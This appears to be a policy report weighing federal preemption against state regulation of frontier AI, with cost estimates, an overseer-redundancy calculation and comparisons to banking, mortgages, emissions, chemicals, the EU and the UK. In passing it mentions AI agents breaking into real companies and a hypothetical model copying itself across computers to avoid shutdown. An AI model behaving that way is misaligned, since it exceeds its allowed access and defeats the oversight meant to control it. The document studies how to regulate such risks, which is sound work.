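The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from economic growth. The calculation credits preemption with the entire 1.5% that AI is forecast to add to GDP by 2035, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if states kept their laws.

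If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion, but the estimate includes no evidence for that share or any other. The remaining $39 billion depends on an assumption that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20% among the government's professional-services contractors. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the total depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

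In another widely used estimate, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) calculate that applying Colorado's original requirements nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. They start from another group's projection that the law would lower productivity in Colorado by 1%, which nobody could check because the law never took effect. The bigger problem is that if all fifty states had Colorado's law, they would have one uniform rule, so the figure estimates the cost of a strict rule rather than differing state rules. Congress could impose the same cost by enacting Colorado's law.

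Crenshaw and Richards also report that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would use AI less under rules like those of Colorado and California. These answers are decent evidence that owners are anxious, but people often overstate in surveys how much a rule would change their behavior.

None of these figures measures the effect of the state frontier laws, which small firms rarely have to consider. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law is meant for small developers. Engine, a startup advocacy group, nonetheless argued that New York's RAISE Act would make it harder for startups to build AI products, according to S&P Global. A startup could pay indirectly if its model supplier passed on the cost, but the amount would probably be tiny. The same article quotes The App Association,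 another small-business group, as admitting that the patchwork's full economic impact "remains uncertain".

The closest official estimate of the reporting work for frontier developers covers the reports that BIS proposed in 2024. BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, gives good reasons to distrust this number. Three industry groups told BIS it was too low, and government auditors have found large errors in other agencies' paperwork estimates. Rinehart asked three language models to estimate the first year's work and got answers from 280 to 1,140 hours, which can at best confirm the order of magnitude.

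The highest outside estimate Rinehart quotes for the BIS rule is $815,500 a year per company. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a "large" developer under the state laws, that is 0.16% of revenue. Even if three states each imposed the same cost and the company could reuse none of its work, the total would be under 0.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the state laws require different work and the Illinois audits could be expensive, but it suggests that paperwork is not a major burden for a company able to train a frontier model.

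Rules on use could cost far more in total because they apply to many ordinary businesses. Using a similar method, Rinehart (2025) estimated in *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, could cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Having Congress take over the regulation of model development and leave use to the states would follow Oates, but it would leave small firms with most of the patchwork of state rules they complain about.

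In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, a study of regulation outside AI, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) used the full text of the Federal Register to identify subjects that several federal agencies oversee at once. They found that fragmentation raised companies' costs and lowered their productivity, profits and growth. It also kept new firms out and made small firms more likely to leave. Inconsistent requirements caused more of this harm than duplicated ones.

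This is the best evidence that divided oversight has drawbacks, though it provides little indication of how large they would be for state AI laws. All the agencies in the study were federal, so moving a subject to Washington does not necessarily make oversight simple. The June 2026 order on AI alone involves at least four agencies. Kalmenovitz and colleagues recommend that agencies coordinate and write rules together, which states can also do.

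### Do the state frontier laws diverge?

So far the states have mostly copied one another. Where California's and New York's versions of a provision differed, Illinois generally took the more demanding one, according to DLA Piper (2026). GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three states' laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set".

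Companies have adjusted to the states' shared model. OpenAI has endorsed it as the basis for a national standard, a process it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California and Illinois both forbid their cities to regulate frontier AI, so even these states accept the case for uniformity within their own borders.

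Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects in *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) that complying with one state's law does not satisfy the other's, even though the two are nearly identical. Omaar calls New York's extra demands a compliance tax that takes money away from safety research.

The three laws do duplicate one another, but a developer can obey all of them at once, and evidence from Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggests that this kind of duplication is less harmful. Omaar also argues that if New York's shorter deadline is right, California's law is inadequate, and if California is right, New York's deadline is unnecessary. She worries that each state has fixed a provisional judgment in law. But California lawmakers are already trying to rewrite SB 53, less than a year after it took effect.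 Congress might be slower to correct a mistaken national deadline.

State chatbot measures differ from one another more than the frontier laws do. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* describes one state measure that would make certain decisions about training conversational AI a felony, while another from the same session only ordered a study. Georgia's bill also covers chatbots embedded in other products. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the December panel about online-safety laws that require companies to verify a user's age but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. These inconsistencies are damaging, and they give Congress a better reason to act than three similar frontier laws do.

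*Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, concludes that most of the bills do not regulate how companies build AI systems. Counts of a thousand or more state AI bills are therefore a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers.

### States as laboratories

The usual defense of state regulation comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law requiring a license to make and sell ice. Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Oates's theorem depends on the same condition. A state can experiment with rules on ice, or on AI prescriptions for acne, without putting other states at risk, but a rule that changed how developers train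 models would affect the whole country.

In *Federalism & Algorithms*, David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, makes the fullest academic case for distributed oversight. He argues that states can run different experiments at the same time and correct them faster than Congress could correct one national rule. Even a failed bill can reveal where companies stand. Because SB 1047 had a real chance of becoming law, companies that had supported regulation in general terms had to take a position on a specific text, and several opposed it.

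CSIS found a similar pattern of learning when it compared state bills up to June 2026. The most demanding proposals failed, and milder ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Lawmakers learned what could pass, which is different from learning what makes AI safer. For example, bills after SB 1047 dropped the requirement to be able to shut a model down. It returned in California's November recommendations, after AI agents had broken into real companies.

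Copying also weakens the argument that states serve as laboratories. As states follow one another more closely, having several regulators costs companies less, but there is also less to learn from it. Rubenstein concedes that if the strictest state sets the standard for everyone, the laboratories look more like "a single lab with multiple locations".

Experiments on frontier developers are also hard to evaluate. To learn whether audits reduce accidents, a researcher would want to compare audited developers with similar unaudited ones. But Illinois will require an audit of every large developer that operates there, and a developer usually has one set of safety practices for the whole company. Other states will learn what an audit costs and whether competent auditors exist, but probably not how many accidents the audits prevented. Rules on use are easier to test because researchers can compare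 patients in Utah, where AI may renew prescriptions, with patients in a state where only doctors can.

The argument for keeping sector regulators depends less on experiments. A new AI agency would have to learn what these regulators already know about their fields, or hire their staff. A national regulator for frontier models could leave their work to them, while one for all uses of AI would duplicate or displace it. Few advocates of central oversight of frontier AI ask for the broader agency.

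### Capture, neglect and repeal

People who favor distributed oversight often distrust the federal government more than they admire the states. Dougherty reported that when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. A federal regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can also fail because Congress does not fund it or because a new president cancels its powers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the description of Biden's 2023 order as the most comprehensive federal action on AI was accurate for only fifteen months.

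Industry can capture state governments too. The Oklahoma law that Brandeis defended protected established ice companies from new competitors, and one of those companies sued to enforce it. Phillips-Robins and Singer write that many people saw New York's decision to replace its own bill with California's text as a concession to the technology industry. When states copy each other's laws, a lobbyist who weakens the first law may also weaken the later ones.

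Still, an industry that wants to block state regulation has to win repeatedly. Illinois took up the audits that California had dropped. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but he signed it. At the federal level, one decision in January 2025 ended the reporting duty for every developer. But that is partly an argument against executive orders, not against national regulators.

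Rubenstein adds that the industry is partly responsible for the patchwork it dislikes. It lobbied hard against federal rules, and its success gave states the reason and the opportunity to write their own. He also accepts that under this arrangement, states with money and technical staff can protect their residents better than poor states can, and large companies can cope with many sets of rules more easily than startups.

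Divided authority is also weak in an emergency. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) defends it as a protection against tyranny, but argues that distributed systems handle large shocks badly and proposes central oversight bodies with the power to demand documents. If a model were copying itself across the country's computers, someone would have to decide within hours whether to shut it down, and three state offices might disagree. The Fable 5 shutdown showed that central authority can be dangerous too. A national emergency power is hard to avoid, but it needs limits like those in the FRONTIER Act.

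### Do more overseers miss fewer hazards?

In a 1969 article in the *Public Administration Review*, the political scientist Martin Landau argued that having several agencies responsible for one problem need not be wasteful. Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares, so the machine keeps working if one part fails. Landau argued that overlapping public agencies can protect the public in the same way, as long as a failure in one does not cause a failure in the others.

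Suppose an overseer misses a given hazard 40% of the time. Three overseers who investigate independently will all miss it only 6.4% of the time:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

Now suppose all three rely on the same report from the developer, and the report omits the hazard 30% of the time. When it does, all three miss the hazard. In the other 70% of cases they read about it, and each still has a 40% chance of failing to recognize it:

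0.30 + (0.70 × 0.064) = 0.345

They now miss the hazard about 34% of the time, more than five times as often. A crowd of overseers wouldn't solve this, because the figure can never fall below the 30% of cases in which the report is silent. The same method gives results for other arrangements:

| Invented arrangement | Chance that everyone misses the hazard |
|---|---|
| One overseer who investigates independently | 40% |
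| Three overseers who investigate independently | 6.4% |
| One overseer who relies on the developer's report | 58% |
| Three overseers who rely on the same report | 34% |
| Two who rely on the report and one who investigates independently | 16% |

The states' system resembles the fourth arrangement more than the second. California, New York and Illinois will receive similar documents and use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so two more offices would probably not have received a report of the break-in at Hugging Face either. Copying definitions saves companies money but makes the regulators likely to miss the same things.

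The last row suggests that getting information from outside the report would be a cheaper improvement than adding states. An auditor with access to the company, a protected whistleblower or a federal laboratory that tests the model can notice what the report left out. Better reports would help about as much. If the omission rate fell from 30% to 10%, three overseers who relied on the report would also miss the hazard about 16% of the time. One national regulator with its own access that missed only 20% of hazards would do better than three states relying on a report with the 30% omission rate.

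Adding overseers also makes false alarms more likely, a drawback of Landau's argument that these figures leave out. If three independent overseers each wrongly raise an alarm about a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so about 27% of the time. The increase hardly matters if an alarm leads to a few questions, but it matters a great deal if any one overseer can stop a release. Overlap is therefore easier to defend for receiving reports and investigating than for licensing or shutting down models.

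### Who regulates, and how strictly

Much of this debate is about how strict the rules should be, although people argue it in terms of federalism. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes how the White House defends preemption partly by attacking the content of "woke" laws in Democratic states. The White House wants a single national standard that is also "minimally burdensome". Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, expects the threat of a presidential veto to keep any federal law light. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) cites national security and asks Congress to suspend certain state laws while it works out a lasting federal framework.

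Many defenders of the states reason similarly. New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* says that the real alternative to state laws is "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". That is a good reason to keep state laws for now, but it would no longer apply if Congress passed a demanding national statute.

Either level of government can be strict or lenient:

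| | **Strict** | **Light** |
|---|---|---|
| **National** | The independent agency to police AI companies that Abdul El-Sayed campaigned for | The White House framework of March 2026 |
| **State** | California's SB 27, if it passes | Texas's 2025 law, which mostly confirms that existing discrimination law applies to AI |

Holding the rules constant is one way to separate the question of who should regulate from the question of how strict the rules should be. Suppose Congress enacted SB 53 word for word in place of the three state laws. Developers would file once, and a federal office could compare the reports with classified findings. But the public would depend on one enforcer, whose priorities could change after any presidential election. People who object to this tradeoff care about who regulates, while those whose answer depends on whether Congress would also add audits or remove the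 penalties are thinking mainly about strictness.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders, and wants states to keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But because Congress has not acted, he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He opposes even a three-year ban on state rules, telling the panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI."

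Schruers said at the same event that the goal was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." On November 19, 2026, Representative Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would replace its limit on state rules with a federal minimum that states could exceed. Companies would then still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Butler says Congress should match the strongest protections in state law, which would leave states with less reason to add their own.

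## How have other fields and countries divided oversight?

The best evidence on dividing oversight comes from banking, where state and federal agencies have both supervised banks for more than a century. Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners who applied the same rules, but mortgages became riskier after a federal agency overrode tougher state laws. Pollution law and chemicals law combine state and federal authority in two different ways, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have already divided responsibility for overseeing AI.

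### Two examiners for the same banks

Banks can choose a state or a national charter, which determines who supervises them. A simple comparison of state and federal regulators would therefore partly measure which banks prefer which regulator. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by studying banks that could not choose their next examiner.

A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under a 1994 law, the state and federal agencies take turns examining many of these banks every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

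Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state examiners, who took turns, gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, undoing some of the federal strictness. During federal turns, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns, but their lending growth did not slow measurably.

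The state supervisors' professional association (CSBS 2012) criticized an early draft of the study. It objected that state and federal examiners consult each other throughout, so their ratings are not independent, and that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. It added that federal agencies had supervised the giant banks that needed rescuing in the financial crisis and had never classed any of them as a problem.

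The first objection does little to weaken the finding, because consultation should make the two ratings more alike and hide part of a real difference. The second is harder to dismiss. In the later draft, Agarwal and colleagues report that banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts. They also report that a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher chance that the bank later got into serious trouble. They accept that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the trouble.

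State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests they were protecting jobs and credit. They were also more lenient in states that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners. The study found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later.

The finding about local economies probably applies to AI too. Officials in California, the industry's home state, may face the most pressure to be lenient in a downturn. They have shown no obvious leniency so far, since the state's attorney general is suing OpenAI. The finding about training is also relevant to the small new state offices.

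The pattern of stricter federal oversight in banking applies less well to AI. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC have a legal right to examine banks and considerable independence from the White House, while CAISI has no right to examine AI developers and little independence. State oversight under the frontier AI laws also differs from bank supervision, because officials mostly read what developers send them.

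In banking, a second overseer could cancel the first one's warning. The study complicates the argument that several overseers miss fewer hazards than one, which assumes that a second can only add warnings. The two agencies had supervised each bank at the same time before they began taking turns. After the change, the banks' ratings became more lenient than those of similar banks outside the system. If several public bodies oversee AI developers, each should therefore be able to act on its own findings without waiting for its turn.

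### Mortgages after the states lost control

States began passing laws against predatory mortgages in 1999. Many of the laws restricted penalties for early repayment, limited large final payments, or made lenders check that borrowers could afford the loan. In February 2004 the OCC, which supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most of these laws. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey them, so researchers could compare the two groups.

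Ding, Quercia and colleagues found in *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012) that default risk rose more among the loans that the OCC had exempted from strong state laws. Their earlier report, *The Preemption Effect* (2010), analyzed about 1.1 million loans made from 2002 to 2006 to see which fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

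The clearest result in that report concerns fixed-rate refinancing. Before the exemption, a national bank's loan had 35% lower odds of default in a state with a strong law than in a state without one. Afterward the odds were only 14% lower, which is a relative increase of about a third:

0.86 ÷ 0.653 ≈ 1.32

Independent companies' loans also got worse, so the exemption cannot explain the whole increase. After adjusting for that trend, Ding and colleagues attributed a 20% increase in the odds of default to the exemption. Columbia Law School's *National Banks Made Riskier Loans That Worsened Foreclosure Crisis, Study Shows* reports that the share of these loans with at least one risky feature, such as interest-only payments, rose from 11% to 29%, but that increase is not adjusted for the general decline in lending standards.

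The results differ by type of loan. The 2010 report found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing and none on loans for buying a home, but the 2012 article describes its results as most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing. The effect's shift from one market to another between versions is a reason for caution, and the article claims only "initial evidence". The exemption also cannot explain the foreclosure crisis by itself, because even in 2007 exempt lenders made less than half of the high-cost loans in states with these laws.

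A later study of the same decision, Di Maggio and Kermani's *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2016), found that the exemption increased annual lending by 11% from 2004 to 2006. Fewer borrowers fell behind on their loans during the boom, but more did in the bust, so the policy would have looked like a success in 2006. Congress could make a similar mistake if it preempted state AI laws and took a few years without visible harm as proof that the laws were unnecessary.

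The two banking results are compatible. In the first case, state and federal examiners applied the same rules, and the federal examiners were stricter. In the mortgage case, a federal agency removed strict state rules and left weaker ones in their place. The mortgage case is therefore much closer to the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 than to a federal law with strong duties of its own. Nobody could repeat the mortgage study for frontier AI, because AI catastrophes, unlike mortgage defaults, are not common enough to count.

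Congress partly reversed the policy in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It made state consumer laws harder for the OCC to override, ended the exemption for banks' subsidiaries, and let state attorneys general enforce federal consumer-finance regulations against national banks.

### California's waiver for car emissions

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, because a different standard in each state would have been very hard for manufacturers to meet. It made an exception for California, which had started controlling car pollution about ten years before the federal government. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the system in her September 2026 ruling in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

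California must determine that its vehicle emission standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones, and then ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver from preemption. The EPA can refuse only if it finds that California's determination was arbitrary, that the state does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the part of the Clean Air Act on federal standards. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years to prepare, so carmakers deal with only two sets of standards. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia follow at least some of California's.

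For half a century this worked much as Congress intended, and the EPA refused a waiver outright only once. In February 2025, the agency reclassified three waivers as "rules". That allowed Congress to use the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it cancel a new federal rule without needing 60 Senate votes to end debate. One waiver covered California's plan to phase out sales of new gas-powered cars by 2035, and the other two covered trucks and engines, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025). President Trump signed the repeals that June, and California and ten other states sued.

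The EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, at least one of them from 2009, and another two in July. Howell ruled against the agency on September 2, noting that the waivers state that they are not rules. Her order requires the EPA to withdraw or correct the reclassifications, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). The administration has appealed. On November 4 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, 2026).

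Once Congress cancels a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one without new legislation. If the administration wins, California could lose its power over tailpipe emissions indefinitely, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*.

A similar design could suit AI, since California again acted early and other states copied its law. Congress could set national rules for frontier developers and let California write one stricter version, which other states could adopt word for word. This would work better for duties to report, publish or accept an audit than for rules on training, because a developer, unlike a carmaker, cannot easily make a different product for each state.

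California needed waivers from a federal agency, and a hostile administration recently found a way to reclassify each one as something Congress could quickly cancel. A statute that itself gave states the right to go further would avoid this problem, because there would be no waiver to reclassify and opponents would have to pass an ordinary bill to remove the right.

### Chemicals: a pause while the federal government decides

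Congress divided oversight differently in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016. Once the EPA publishes the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical, states may not adopt new restrictions on that chemical. The pause ends when the EPA publishes its findings or when the review deadline passes, whichever comes first. The Act allows three years for a review, with an extension of up to six months.

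Existing state restrictions stay in force during the pause. A state can ask for an exemption, which the EPA must grant if the state has a concern based on peer-reviewed science and meets other conditions. After the review, a federal restriction or a finding that the chemical is safe enough generally displaces state restrictions that cover the same risks and uses.

Without the deadline, the EPA could have blocked the states for years just by failing to finish its reviews. It began reviewing its first twenty high-priority chemicals in December 2019 and published the scopes in 2020. By mid-2023, the latest date the Act allowed, it had not finished any of them. The pause ended anyway, and states could act again while the reviews continued.

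The three-year bar in the Great American AI Act would apply to state rules on developing any AI model, whether or not a federal office was studying the danger. A bar based on the chemicals law would instead start only when, for example, CAISI opened a formal review of how models help with biological weapons, and would end if CAISI missed its deadline. The chemicals law also preserves state reporting duties that the federal government does not already impose. An AI law with the same exception would leave most of SB 53 in place until federal reporting duties began.

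The comparison is weakest on timing, because a chemical stays the same during a three-year review, while a frontier model may be obsolete before the review ends. A federal AI review would have to study a type of danger instead of a particular model, and finish in months.

### The EU: one office for models, national authorities for uses

The EU's AI Act assigns oversight of general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office. National authorities oversee most of the systems that companies build with those models, such as hiring tools. The Act often gives this work to existing regulators. For example, financial supervisors oversee high-risk AI in banks, and product-safety authorities oversee AI in machinery.

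Central control of models avoids a problem the EU had with its data-protection law. Under that law, the country where a company has its European headquarters normally leads the investigation, and critics have long accused Ireland, where many US technology companies have theirs, of moving slowly. Agarwal and colleagues' finding about local economies suggests why a host country might hesitate.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that release new general-purpose models in the EU to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Many models below California's threshold of 10^26 are therefore subject to the EU's strictest duties.

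The Commission could not enforce these duties with fines until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, and order its developer to restrict it or take it off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

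Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Under the code, developers report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days. Unlike California's law, the code does not require that someone be hurt before a breach must be reported.

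The national half of the system is further behind. Many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. In May 2026 EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal to postpone them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

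The provision of the EU AI Act most worth copying lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help when it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the underlying model. The AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. The FDA and state insurance commissioners have the same difficulty with products built on other companies' models, but no US law gives them a similar right. Congress could create one without preempting any state law.

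The EU's limits on its member states would be harder to copy in the United States. The AI Act largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, but their governments negotiated and voted on it, and each has a seat on the board that coordinates its application. US states have no comparable role in writing or applying federal law, so they have more reason to insist on keeping their own powers.

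### The UK: sector regulators and a testing institute

Britain has no general AI law. In a 2023 policy paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator deals with medical AI, and the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in financial services. The principles are not legally binding, so each regulator relies on the powers it already has.

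The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government as a whole. It has several times CAISI's budget and still publishes findings, but it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model and could only try to persuade a developer that refused.

A law could close that gap. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised one with binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the new government repeated the aim in vaguer terms. There is no public sign that it has since introduced such a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a separate bill to create an AI authority, but it has little chance of passing without government support.

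Britain is the closest comparison to the current US federal arrangement, because both rely on sector regulators and voluntary testing. Its experience suggests that more money for CAISI would produce better tests and more public knowledge, but would not guarantee access to the models. Britain has no equivalent of the US state frontier AI laws.

### Choices in a mixed design

| Arrangement | What states or countries may add | Who enforces |
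|---|---|---|
| **US consumer finance since 2010** | Stricter rules, unless they significantly interfere with national banks' powers | Federal agencies and state attorneys general |
| **US car emissions** | One stricter set of standards, which California writes and others may copy | The EPA, California and the states that copy it |
| **US chemicals** | No new restrictions during a federal review; older ones remain | The EPA, and states that adopt identical rules |
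| **EU AI Act** | Very little | The AI Office for models; national authorities for most systems |

Where federal rules are weak or untested, the mortgage studies support a federal floor that states can exceed, because a ceiling would remove stricter state protections before anyone knew how well they worked. A ceiling is easier to defend if the federal duties are at least as strict as the state duties they replace. California's waiver is a compromise that lets other states adopt one stricter set of rules.

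**Time limits.** A bar on state rules can end on a fixed date, as in the Great American AI Act, or when a federal agency completes a task or misses its deadline, as in the chemicals law. The second method gives the agency a reason to hurry and lets states regulate again if it misses the deadline, but companies cannot know in advance when the bar will end.

**Joint enforcement.** Congress can write one set of rules and let both the federal government and the states enforce it. Developers would then follow the same rules everywhere, and a president who lost interest in enforcing them could not stop the states from suing. Companies may fear being fined twice for the same mistake. The chemicals law addresses this by barring states from fining a company for a violation that the EPA has already adequately punished.

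**Recognition of equivalent rules.** A government can also accept compliance with another government's rules in place of its own, as SB 53 would for incident reports under a federal standard. Federal bank regulators similarly accept a state examination in place of their own after considering the state banking department's budget, its reports and whether it has professional accreditation. But Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were still more lenient than federal ones under this system. A federal AI office that accepted state-required audits would therefore need to repeat some of them and compare the results.
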